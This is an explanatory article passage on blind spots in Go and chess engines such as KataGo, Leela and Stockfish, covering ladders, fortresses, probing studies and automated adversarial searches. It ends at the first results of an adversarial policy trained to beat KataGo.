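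The engine won all 20 games despite sudden drops in its evaluation, some of them over ladders. Such a drop means that the engine had rated its position too highly and corrected the rating only after playing the moves that made its position worse. Tian and colleagues published the evaluations for eight selected games, with the names of the players removed at the players' request. These evaluations confirm that the drops happened but do not show how often the players caused them deliberately.

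A player who wins points in a local fight has to keep them for the rest of the game. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz that when engines beat people, there may be one clear mistake worth three points, but most of the loss usually comes from many moves that each give up a fraction of a point. Someone who loses a tenth of a point per move gives back ten points in 100 moves. For the player to win, an engine's misread ladder therefore has to be worth many points or come late in the game.

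The ladder weakness therefore met the first condition in at least some of these games but did not meet the second in any of them. The engine still read ladders poorly, but a blind spot can appear in play without giving anyone a way to win.

### The Flying Dagger

In Go, a joseki is a standard sequence of moves in a corner that experts consider fair to both sides. Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, named after a Chinese professional, is one of the most complicated. It usually develops from an early invasion of a corner, and some versions last around 50 moves and spread far beyond that corner. A single wrong choice can lose a large group. Morse says that even after years of study, people still catch each other out with it in competitive games.

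Several Go programs also misplayed this sequence. A player who knew the right continuation could choose it at the start of the game, wait for the program's mistake and come out well ahead. The researcher in the discussion with Wu said that the sequence and ladders were once widespread weaknesses, but that they no longer win consistently against top programs because developers have created specific countermeasures.

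The researcher distinguished both from the team's own attack on KataGo. As far as the team knew, that attack was the first that could consistently beat top programs using substantial search without repeating specific sequences of moves. The simplest form of repetition is to replay the key moves of a game the engine once lost. If the engine always answers in the same way, this can produce any number of wins, but they all repeat the same result.

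A memorised sequence is a weaker finding than a general method, partly because the engine may deviate from it. If the engine has to make 25 moves before its mistake and has a 95% chance of playing the expected move each time, it will follow the whole line in about 28% of games. In the other games, the player has to continue without a prepared line against a much stronger opponent. A player with a general method understands what kind of position to aim for and can get there by another route.

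A single sequence also gives less evidence of why the engine fails than a recurring pattern does. A mistake on move 40 of a complicated corner fight may mean only that the engine did not search far enough, and training on that sequence could remove the mistake without changing anything else. If the engine fails whenever a group forms a large ring, regardless of the corner or the order of moves, the failure suggests that the engine computes something wrongly.

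The Flying Dagger meets the three conditions for an exploit against a program that reliably misplays it, at least until the program changes. It does not qualify as a blind spot, because no short rule decides its positions. Experts know the right moves because they, and later the engines, worked them out one variation at a time.

### Shin Jin-seo's games against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, then the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He took a two-stone handicap, starting each game with two black stones on the board, and White received only half a point in compensation. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), gives his lead at the start of the last game as 18.5 points and his chance of winning as 99%.

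Shin lost the first game and won the next two. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported the loss in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), the first win in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), and the second win in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). The last column is the starting lead minus the winning margin, taking 18.5 points as the lead in both games.

| Game | Result | Moves | Points Shin gave back |
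|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 | |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

In an even game, a player who gives back 7 or 14 points loses by about that much. This is only a rough guide to how much of the result came from the handicap, because Shin would have played differently without a lead. Morse says that in the third game Shin often gave up a little value to keep the position simple. In the last game, Shin lost only about 0.06 points per move, which is extremely accurate for a person, but he still gave up points to the engine overall.

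The 99% estimate comes from games between equally strong players, so it does not mean that a professional normally wins from this position. Professionals often play Tencent's engine FineArt online with the same handicap and a minute per move, and Morse estimates that FineArt wins around 90% of these games. If Shin had a 10–15% chance in each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three was only 3–6%. Either he was very lucky, or his own strength and the conditions of this match gave him much better odds.

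Shin had much more time than in those online games. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns. The second game lasted 4 hours and 50 minutes, of which KataGo can have used at most about 50 minutes.

Even with the short limit, KataGo was still stronger than any human. The team that trained the adversary estimated that the version it attacked was already stronger than the best human at about 128 visits per move, and far stronger at 512. A good graphics card can run thousands of visits in 20 seconds. But KataGo also had to make up 18.5 points against Shin, and a longer search could have helped with that. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the search still made ELF OpenGo about 200 Elo points stronger. Morse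 also reports that people who followed the second game at home with much longer searches got different moves from KataGo during the main fight.

KataGo's approach to the handicap also mattered. It has a setting for games against weaker players that makes it play aggressive, complicated moves they are likely to answer wrongly. Its developers trained this setting by having a copy with many visits per move play one with few. Without the setting, the search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so KataGo gains little by setting traps, even when it is far behind. Morse believes the organisers left the setting off or turned it down. He is less sure about the first game, in which KataGo's unusual opening looked as if the setting was on. Shin took the opening as an attempt to exploit him, played too cautiously and then attacked too hard to make up for it.

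### How much Shin's wins owed to known weaknesses

Shin used what he knew about KataGo in the second game, which he opened with the Flying Dagger. Other players had used this opening to draw mistakes from engines, but Shin used it to leave KataGo fewer places to catch up. He had memorised the correct moves, partly by studying with KataGo, so he could fill about a quarter of the board without giving much away. KataGo has no information about who its opponent is, so it cannot allow for a professional who has memorised the line.

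KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that even with the plan, he thought at one point he would lose. In the third game he avoided fights from the beginning, built a large area from the top of the board to the centre after an attack at move 80, and played carefully until the end.

Shin won both games by keeping a lead against an engine that did little to complicate the game. Neither win required KataGo to misjudge a position, because it was behind from the first move. According to Morse, it stayed behind throughout the second game, including during the fighting, and the weakness with cyclic groups played no part in either win. Shin's method worked twice in a row, so it was more repeatable than Lee's move 78, but it only works for a player who is already ahead.

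Earlier results also suggest that the handicap was the main factor. In 2018, Shin lost all five of his even games against the weaker ELF OpenGo, with unlimited time. In his farewell match against the Korean program HanDol, Lee Sedol won one of his two games with a two-stone handicap and lost the only even game (The Korea Times, 2021). Neither comparison is exact, because Shin has improved since 2018 and HanDol is a different engine.

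PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* overstates the result by describing Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. He was the first professional to beat it in an official game, but the amateur Kellin Pelrine had won even games against it three years earlier by exploiting its weakness with cyclic groups. Pelrine is a far weaker player than Shin and had no head start, so his wins are much better evidence of errors in the engine than Shin's, which are better evidence of how well a person can now play.

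The Guangzhou newspaper's report also suggests why professionals rarely find such errors during a game. When an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent assumes the engine has calculated the consequences, and backs off. This is usually sensible, but it means the opponent may not attack a group that the engine has wrongly evaluated as safe.

Nobody has repeated Shin's games under different conditions, so the effect of the time limit cannot be separated from that of the missing handicap setting. Morse says the sponsors hope to hold the match every year. The next one may provide a rough test, since he says KataGo may be allowed to calculate during Shin's turns and use its handicap setting, with the two stones unchanged.

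## When a misjudged position shows a missing concept

A wrong evaluation alone does not show that an engine lacks a concept, just as a grandmaster who overlooks a mate in one still has the concept of checkmate. Even so, people who find a blind spot often conclude that the engine does not understand fortresses or cannot read ladders.

### The argument and its premises

The reasoning from a failure to a concept gap goes like this:

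1. A short general rule decides every position in a certain class.
2. The engine gives wrong verdicts on positions in that class.
3. Nothing else explains these failures.
4. So the engine lacks the rule.

Nobody can list every possible explanation, so the argument is never a proof. It is only as strong as the evidence against the alternatives.

The premise about a short rule holds best for liberties, because they can be counted mechanically for a group of any shape. Reading a simple ladder is nearly as mechanical, but it doesn't determine the best move, because a broken ladder can be worth starting. The Go endgames that Berlekamp and Wolfe studied have an exact theory, but explaining it takes a book. A fortress has a short definition, but knowing it isn't enough to find the set of safe positions. In Rudolph's problem, a person needs separate arguments for the pawns, the rooks, the bishop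 and the king. An engine that fails there may lack the skill to construct such arguments, as people sometimes do. Whitaker, for example, knew what a fortress was but still announced a draw in a lost position.

The misjudgments also have to form a pattern, since a single failure could be a slip. Getting some of the questions right can be no evidence of understanding. Leela Zero's network 45, for example, gave the same answer whether or not a ladder worked, so it was right half the time.

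It also matters whether "the engine" means the network alone or the network with its search. Network 57 had no rule for ladders in its policy, but with search the engine could read the ladders in xela's test reliably, though slowly.

A network has a concept gap if it computes nothing that corresponds to the rule, or computes it only for certain shapes and directions. A network might also misjudge a position because it computes the right answer but gives it too little weight in the output, in which case the concept isn't missing.

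### Other explanations for the same failure

In principle, too little search can explain any failure in chess. The fifty-move rule makes every line finite, so a long enough search would score every fortress as a draw without any concept of a fortress. On this view, a general rule only saves search time. Too little search is the right explanation for Plaskett's puzzle. In a newly completed fortress, however, the search finds almost nothing that would correct the score until the fifty-move limit is near.

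A low prior can make an engine overlook the right move even if its network would evaluate that move correctly. In ez4u's ladder experiment, Leela Zero corrected its evaluation soon after he played the neglected move on the board, so there is no sign that the value network lacked a rule. But a low prior can't explain why an engine misjudges a completed fortress, because the search visits many positions inside the fortress and still scores them wrongly.

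A network may misjudge a position because similar ones were rare in its training, but that doesn't rule out a missing concept. If the network never learned about fortresses because it hardly ever encountered one, the missing concept is a result of that rarity. Rarity is an alternative explanation only if the network has learned the general rule but an unfamiliar board disrupts its processing before the rule can apply. A chess position in which one player has nine bishops could cause such a failure.

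A network can also be too shallow, as Leela Zero's five-block networks were for the long ladder in xela's test. Counting liberties along a winding chain of 60 stones could take up to 30 blocks, because information travels two points per block. In a transformer, any square can receive information from any other in a single layer, which removes the limit on distance, but the number of steps is still limited. Distance is a poor explanation for why engines misjudge fortresses, because a chessboard is only eight squares wide.

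### Whether fortress errors matter

The remaining explanation is that engine developers optimise for wins, and recognising fortresses hardly helps an engine win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a version of the LessWrong post about a locked position with useless rooks, argues that such errors barely affect Stockfish's dominance. The post puts Stockfish's rating at 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, which in theory makes it a 100-to-1 favourite against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Yet Stockfish misjudges a position that beginners can evaluate. The post uses this as an analogy for AI that could overpower humanity without being better at everything.

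The author assumed that Stockfish's contributors had almost certainly tried to remove the flaw. A commenter disagreed, explaining that fortresses are rare and that the developers have not focused on them. Every change to Stockfish has to pass Fishtest, which plays the new version against the old one, and fortress detection has not added enough strength to justify the extra code. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish without this flaw.

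A rough calculation shows why Fishtest would reject such code. Suppose fortress detection gains half a point in one game out of 1,000. Between equal opponents, that adds about 0.35 Elo. If doubling an engine's speed adds 50 Elo, code that slows it by 1% loses about 0.7 Elo, twice the gain. Even without the slowdown, confirming a 0.35 Elo improvement would take more than a million games.

The author replied that fixing this one case would leave a deeper flaw, because the engine evaluates a position piece by piece and not as a whole. Crystal, the Stockfish version with fortress detection, did hardly better than Stockfish 15 on the Penrose set. This gives the author's view some support and shows that the flaw is harder to remove than the commenter expected.

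The argument about strength explains why a gap can persist but does not rule one out. It also depends on the opponents, because ratings come from games in which few players aim for locked positions. Nakamura deliberately aimed for one against Rybka and won.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Experimenters can distinguish between these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If a network has no general rule, the tests should give these results:

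| Test | Fortress | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a matched pair | Nearly the same score for a closed wall and one with a gap | Nearly the same policy with and without a breaker |
| Move one piece or stone by one point | The score changes gradually, or not at all, when a gap opens | The answer changes gradually or in the wrong place |
| Add irrelevant pieces or stones | The score rises with every useless piece | Stones away from the ladder's path change the answer |
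| Raise the visits | The score stays wrong until the fifty-move limit comes into range | The search has to solve each ladder separately |
| Enlarge the network | The error remains | The error remains even when the network can connect both ends |
| Train from the failed positions | It learns close relatives but not new structures | It learns the trained lengths and directions only |

Some errors can point to a cause other than a missing concept. An error that disappears with moderately more visits probably came from too little search. If it disappears after someone plays the right first move, the error came from the policy. If a bigger network with the same training gets the position right, the smaller one was too shallow.

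xela's ladder test was a matched pair, and Leela Zero's middle-sized networks failed it in the way the table predicts. Network 258 passed, but it was larger than the others and had also trained for longer, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered. Uberdude's proposal to shift the breaker one point at a time would have been a better test of a general rule.

The clearest evidence that an engine lacks the concept of a fortress comes from adding useless pieces. When Zahavy and colleagues removed the black queen from Penrose's position and gave White nine harmless bishops, Stockfish's evaluation switched from a win for Black to a win for White, so the evaluation followed the material.

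This test needs a control, because a board with nine bishops may be too strange for a network to process properly. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, measured how much strange boards matter. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's moves, after removing every position with extra pieces of a type or with two same-coloured bishops. It uses no search, and nothing forces it to play legal moves. Some of their results were:

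| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the excluded piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other game positions with too many pieces of a type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Composed boards with 3–15 knights and 2–4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

An extra queen barely affected the puzzle results, but on the composed boards the network's choice of moves became much worse, even though most of its moves were still legal. An engine's failure with nine bishops is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the concept of a fortress than its failure with one. A fair control would give the attacker the same nine bishops in an easily won position and check whether the engine evaluates it correctly.

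An irrelevant piece can also change an engine's answer when the engine has the relevant concept. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A Leela Chess Zero network, playing without search, gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. The network could find the mate, so its first answer did not come from a missing concept of checkmate. The change shows only that the irrelevant pawn influenced its choice.

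Longer searches improved Stockfish 15's results on the Penrose set much more than AlphaZero's. Some of Stockfish's failures were therefore due to too little search, so its failures are weaker evidence of a missing concept than AlphaZero's.

Training from the failed positions gives the best evidence on whether rarity explains the failures. As the table predicts for a network without a general rule, the smaller AlphaZero learned the Penrose set this way but failed on a family of positions that Zahavy and colleagues had held back. However, the network trained on only 36 positions, and it might have learned something more general from thousands of different fortresses.

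### Human concepts inside a network

Researchers have also looked for concepts directly inside networks. They usually train a probe, a small program that uses a layer's internal numbers to predict whether a position has some feature, such as a pair of bishops. If the probe is accurate on new positions, the layer contains information about that feature.

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed Stockfish's network and compared it with the evaluation experts had written by hand. The network could recognise certain threats without search. They also describe earlier work that found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network. That network learned about material early in training and about subtler matters later.

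Probing can find only the concepts researchers test for. Many of those concepts came from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, which has 13 terms, including material, king safety and passed pawns. None of them measures whether an attacker can break in. The closest, "Winnable", lowers the score in certain endings known to be hard to win, such as queen against rook. It covers only special cases, so even Stockfish's developers had not given the engine a general rule for fortresses.

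A year later, the same researchers questioned what probes prove. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), retrained Stockfish's network several times, each time leaving out every training position with a particular feature. Each version then played 9,000 games against the normal one:

| Feature left out of training | Loss of strength (Elo) |
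|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair in the normal network with almost the same accuracy, but leaving out the bishop pair reduced strength twice as much as leaving out the knight pair did. A probe's accuracy therefore does not show how much a network relies on a concept. Across the six concepts, the accuracy of the best type of probe correlated at 0.73 with the loss of strength. The drop in accuracy after retraining correlated at 0.92, though six concepts are too few for a precise figure.

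These experiments also included deliberate concept gaps. The network that had never trained on a bishop-pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without a queen advantage valued the queen at about half a pawn less. So leaving a kind of position out of training can cause a specific, predictable misjudgement with very little loss of strength. Fortresses are much rarer than any of these features, so an engine could misjudge them and still win nearly every game against people.

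A probe can also fail when the network does have the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson trained another network to compress a chess position to 32 numbers and reconstruct it. The reconstruction was almost perfect, so the 32 numbers had to contain the information about White's queen. Yet a linear probe for the queen became less accurate during training, because the network had come to store that information in a form the probe could not read.

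### Concept recognition on shuffled boards

Chess960 is chess with the back-rank pieces shuffled, which makes memorised openings useless. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used it in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) to test whether a chess transformer had learned general concepts. Experts chose 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, such as control of the centre. The researchers trained probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on the shuffled ones.

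The probes were less accurate on the shuffled positions. For knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away, the accuracy of the best type of probe fell from 83.6% on ordinary positions to 72.4% on shuffled ones. For control of the centre, it fell from 77.2% to 72.9%. The paper gives the overall drop as 10–20%, but its table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

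Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and does not understand the concepts. The experiment can't fully support this, because the researchers trained the probes on ordinary positions too. A probe that learned some accidental feature of normal openings would do worse on shuffled boards even if the network's concept worked perfectly. Training the probes only on Chess960 gave even lower accuracy for several concepts, but with 240 positions the cause could be too little data.

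They also found that accuracy fell from about 80–85% to 50–65% in deeper layers, and they described the later layers as alien. Pálsson and Björnsson's compression experiment suggests that the information may still be present, but in a form that these probes detect poorly.

Mészáros and colleagues tested a similar network on the shuffled starting positions of Chess960, where 96.5% of its moves were legal. It chose Stockfish's top move 22.7% of the time, but this is a harsh measure because many first moves are reasonable. It chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves 88.8% of the time, whereas random choices among the roughly 20 legal moves would do so about half the time. The network therefore applied the rules almost completely to the new positions, and its strategy in part.

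### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

A network that only matched patterns would do nothing like calculating future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether Leela Chess Zero's network looks ahead with the search switched off (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, and found three signs of look-ahead.

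Researchers made a small change to each position, such as moving one piece, and copied Leela's internal numbers for a single square from the changed position into the original. In the tenth layer, the square where Leela's piece would land on its second move mattered far more than most others. Copying the numbers for that square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

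They also found a part of the network, called an attention head, that often carries information from that future square back to the square of the first move. Setting one of its numbers to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict where the piece would land on Leela's next turn with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

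Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to seven half-moves, where the evidence became weak but not negligible. Cruz also found that the network processes alternative lines and that its look-ahead mechanism varies with the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less in other cases.

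This is good evidence that the network does more than memorise positions. But it also fits a network that has separate methods for different common situations instead of one general procedure. Looking seven half-moves ahead also doesn't help in a locked position, where the draw may be 100 half-moves away. To recognise a fortress at once, a network needs a way to judge that the attacker can never make progress.

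### How a network can have a concept and misapply it

A network can compute the right answer and still produce the wrong one. Its final output combines many signals, and a correct signal can lose to the others. Suppose two moves are possible, and the network's total score for the wrong one is higher by d. The usual formula gives the right move a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^d)

If a network scores the right move one logit below its only rival, the move gets 27% of the probability, and a search will examine it thoroughly. If the gap is five logits, the move gets 0.7%, or about five visits out of 800. The network may contain the same correct signal in both cases. Human rules such as "a group with two eyes is alive" override every other consideration, but nothing in the structure of a network guarantees that one signal will override the rest.

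Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many such cases in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They applied the network's final policy calculation to each earlier layer to see which move it would have chosen at that stage. In 8,648 puzzles, this gave the correct move at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, and a probe predicted Leela's next move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of the solved ones.

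The correct move began a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency to choose safe moves, which becomes stronger in the late layers. To test this, they shifted the network's internal numbers in a direction that made it respond less to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

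On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. With the change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than restore solutions that earlier layers had found. It made sacrifices more likely in general, and sacrifices are often correct in puzzles. The 71.7% therefore probably overstates how often a preference for safety had suppressed a solution the network had already found.

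Other results make the failures look even less like a missing concept. In 97% of the 8,648 puzzles, Leela's value network rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move Leela chose. When the researchers ran the search used in training, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the visits. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to choose that move. The complete engine also solved them with enough search, though it needed more than it would have with the policy from the second-to-last layer. Too little search and a low prior fully explain the engine's failures on these puzzles.

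Lin and colleagues examined the network's internal signals to learn why it missed the mate on h7, and found that the signals encoded the relevant facts. One group encoded that White's bishop on d3 supported the capture, and strongly suppressing that group lowered the move's probability from 28.8% to 0.7%. Another signal encoded which squares Black's rook defended. When the researchers altered it to mark h7 as defended, the probability fell to 9.3%.

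They explain the effect of the g2 pawn by a chain of signals in the network about the safety of White's king and queen. The pawn protects the queen on h3, so without it there is more reason to move the queen. But directly changing the signal for a queen exchange raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn raised it by 63 points. Their explanation may be right, but it accounts for only a small part of the effect.

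Nobody has done a comparable study of a fortress. If AlphaZero has the concept of a fortress but still misjudges one, its value network must contain some signal that a locked position is drawn, and other signals must outweigh it. The smaller AlphaZero first evaluated Penrose's position as a win for the side with almost no pieces, which suggests that this is not the explanation.

### When the missing concept is only the expert's

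Experts may also call a concept missing because the engine does not use their version of it. Wu's point about fighting liberties is an example, since a researcher who found no count of liberties as the rules define them in a Go network might wrongly conclude that the network cannot count liberties.

The features that Lin and colleagues found in Leela match human descriptions only loosely. They labelled one feature as the threat of checkmate by the opponent's queen. The label was correct 67% of the time when the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that fit the label. They suspect that the network makes finer distinctions than the label does. Other features had no recognisable meaning. Some of these may result from flaws in the method, and some may be useful ideas that people don't have. Pálsson and Björnsson mention a project that extracted new concepts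 from an engine and taught them to grandmasters.

Defining a concept gap by wrong evaluations avoids mistaking an unfamiliar method for a missing concept. A network that evaluates every locked position correctly has no gap, however it does so. Scoring Rudolph's finished wall as lost for White is an error whatever concepts the network uses, because Black cannot win. By this standard, the lower probe accuracy on shuffled chessboards does not show a gap, because the probe's errors are not the network's. Leela Zero's failures to detect that a large group is in atari are much better evidence, because they are wrong evaluations.

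## Automated search for positions and opponents that defeat engines

People found the errors described so far because they knew what to look for, such as a wall of locked pawns or a long group with one liberty. An automated search without that knowledge needs another way to detect an engine's errors. Researchers have used exact endgame results, pairs of positions that must have the same value, longer searches by the same engine, and the results of complete games. Using complete games has been by far the most effective method, and it produced a program that wins more than 90% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level.

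### Comparing engines with solved endgames

With a tablebase, a program can test an engine on every position of an ending, so the error rate does not depend on which positions a collector liked. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, did this for Leela Chess Zero with three and four pieces on the board. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, for example from a win to a draw. These are some of the totals for a strong network:

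| Ending (besides the kings) | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

Across all six four-piece endings tested, the network alone made a mistake in about one in 430 positions, compared with about one in 29,000 for the engine with 400 visits.

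The mistakes were more common in rare kinds of position. Only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions are draws, and the network misplayed 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. It also made more mistakes in positions whose distance from checkmate was rare. This fits the idea that networks make more mistakes in positions that were rare in their training, although Haque and colleagues measured rarity in the tables, not in Lc0's training games.

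Search occasionally replaced a correct move with a worse one. In one ending with a king and a pawn on each side, White wins by pushing the pawn to d4, and the policy network gave that move a slightly higher probability. But the value network gave a higher score to a king move that only draws, so the search chose the king move. Lc0 did not settle on the winning move until about 2,700 visits.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller added Stockfish 15.1 and a sample of five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish's network erred in 1.5% of the won positions and 1.7% of the drawn ones, and Lc0's in 1.3% and 1.1%. Some of Stockfish's errors look elementary. With a queen and a rook against a lone pawn, it misplayed only 2,388 of about 930,000 wins, but in 87% of those errors White was already attacking the pawn, which a person would normally just take.

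Stockfish relies on search far more than Lc0 does, so a test of its network alone is weak evidence of how well it plays. Searching only 400 positions removed a large share of both engines' mistakes in the endings where Sadmine and colleagues tried it. They also set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating option offered. That option is meant to weaken the engine, so it may have caused some of the errors.

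*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used an exact solver for Go endgames that split into separate regions. On Berlekamp and Wolfe's 22 original problems, KataGo's strong network chose a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with 100 visits. On easier positions from the solver's own games, the figures were 94% and 98%.

With longer searches, up to 102,400 visits, the strong network's results first improved and then got worse. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move at 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. Husna and Müller found that many of its errors came in simple endgames with long corridors, where several moves are worth almost the same. KataGo often chose a plain capture worth slightly less than the best move.

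This method gives reliable error rates, but only for positions that have already been solved. Rudolph's fortress, with its sixteen pawns, has too many pieces for any existing tablebase, and no solver covers the middle of a Go game.

### Positions that must have the same score

A program can also catch an engine in an error without knowing the right answer. If two positions must have the same value and the engine scores them differently, at least one score is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this in a general form. Let f(x) be the engine's score for a position x. If a relation P between positions guarantees a relation Q between their true values, the engine should satisfy

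P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, P could be "x₂ is x₁ rotated by 90 degrees, with no pawns and no castling", and Q could be "the two scores are equal". Only pawn moves and castling depend on the board's orientation, so rotating the board cannot change the result.

They ran four such checks on Lc0, with 400 visits per position.

| Change to the position | Positions | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
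|---|---|---|---|
| Turn or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

In the first check, about 180 boards had a difference greater than 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a win. Such errors can also affect games. In a position from a master-level game, Lc0 estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

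Searching eight times as long reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that have produced the largest differences. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling against Lc0 at 1,600 visits.

A consistency check cannot find an error that the engine makes consistently. If an engine scores Rudolph's finished wall as lost for White, it will probably score the colour-swapped position as lost for Black. The score also stays nearly constant after each recommended move, so the position would pass the recommended-move check too. Guid and Bratko treated a flat score as a warning, but here it would count as good behaviour. The failures the method finds are definitely errors, but most are isolated, with no known feature that a person could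 use to build more.

### Stones that should make no difference

In 2022, Lan and colleagues searched for one or two stones that would make KataGo choose a bad move when added to a Go position. They used a longer search by KataGo to check that the added stones were harmless. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, reports that Lan's team could make KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two moves that barely changed the winning chances it estimated at 800 visits.

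Wang and colleagues point out two limits. KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves as input, and in the altered position this history implies that KataGo has just chosen a strange move. An attacker would also need to make KataGo play that move, and anyone able to do that could win more simply by making it resign.

The same team estimates that KataGo becomes superhuman at roughly 128 visits, so these errors come from a player below that level. The method also uses KataGo at 800 visits to determine which stones are harmless, so it can find only errors that this longer search corrects.

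### Training a program to beat one engine

Wang and colleagues gave up control over the board. Their adversary starts from an empty board and can only place stones or pass. It may run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read the numbers inside it. KataGo itself stays fixed and does not learn during the attack. The training works like this:

1. The adversary starts with a small network of six blocks and random numbers, so it knows nothing about Go. Starting from scratch also encourages it to try things that a good player would not.
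2. It plays against KataGo and learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. At first it loses nearly every game. It can still learn from losses because its network also has to predict details such as who will own each point at the end.
3. Before each move it runs a tree search of 600 visits. On its own turns, the search uses the usual PUCT rule. On KataGo's turns, it draws the move from KataGo's actual policy network.
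4. Once it wins more than half its games, it moves on to a stronger KataGo network. After reaching the strongest, it faces longer and longer searches, and from then on it has to win 75% of its games before each step up.

The third step raises the scores of traps. Suppose a move wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo defends. An ordinary search assumes a good defence and scores the move close to −1. If KataGo's policy gives the defence a probability of only 2%, the adversary's search scores the same move as 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96.

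This model of KataGo leaves out KataGo's own search. A more accurate version runs a full search for every simulated KataGo move, which usually takes too much compute. The team tried it on five positions in which the adversary had trapped KataGo and then let it escape. With this version, the adversary found the winning move in all five, though in one it needed 100,000 simulated visits.

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method, approximate best response, and used it against a private copy of AlphaZero. Their method also samples the opponent's moves from the opponent's policy during search and increases the opponent's search step by step during training. Their adversary won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. The 65% result is more impressive the stronger AlphaZero is at that setting. Wang and colleagues compared it with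 other programs of known strength, and their estimates range from about 300th in the world to slightly superhuman.

### The passing attack

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took about 20 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

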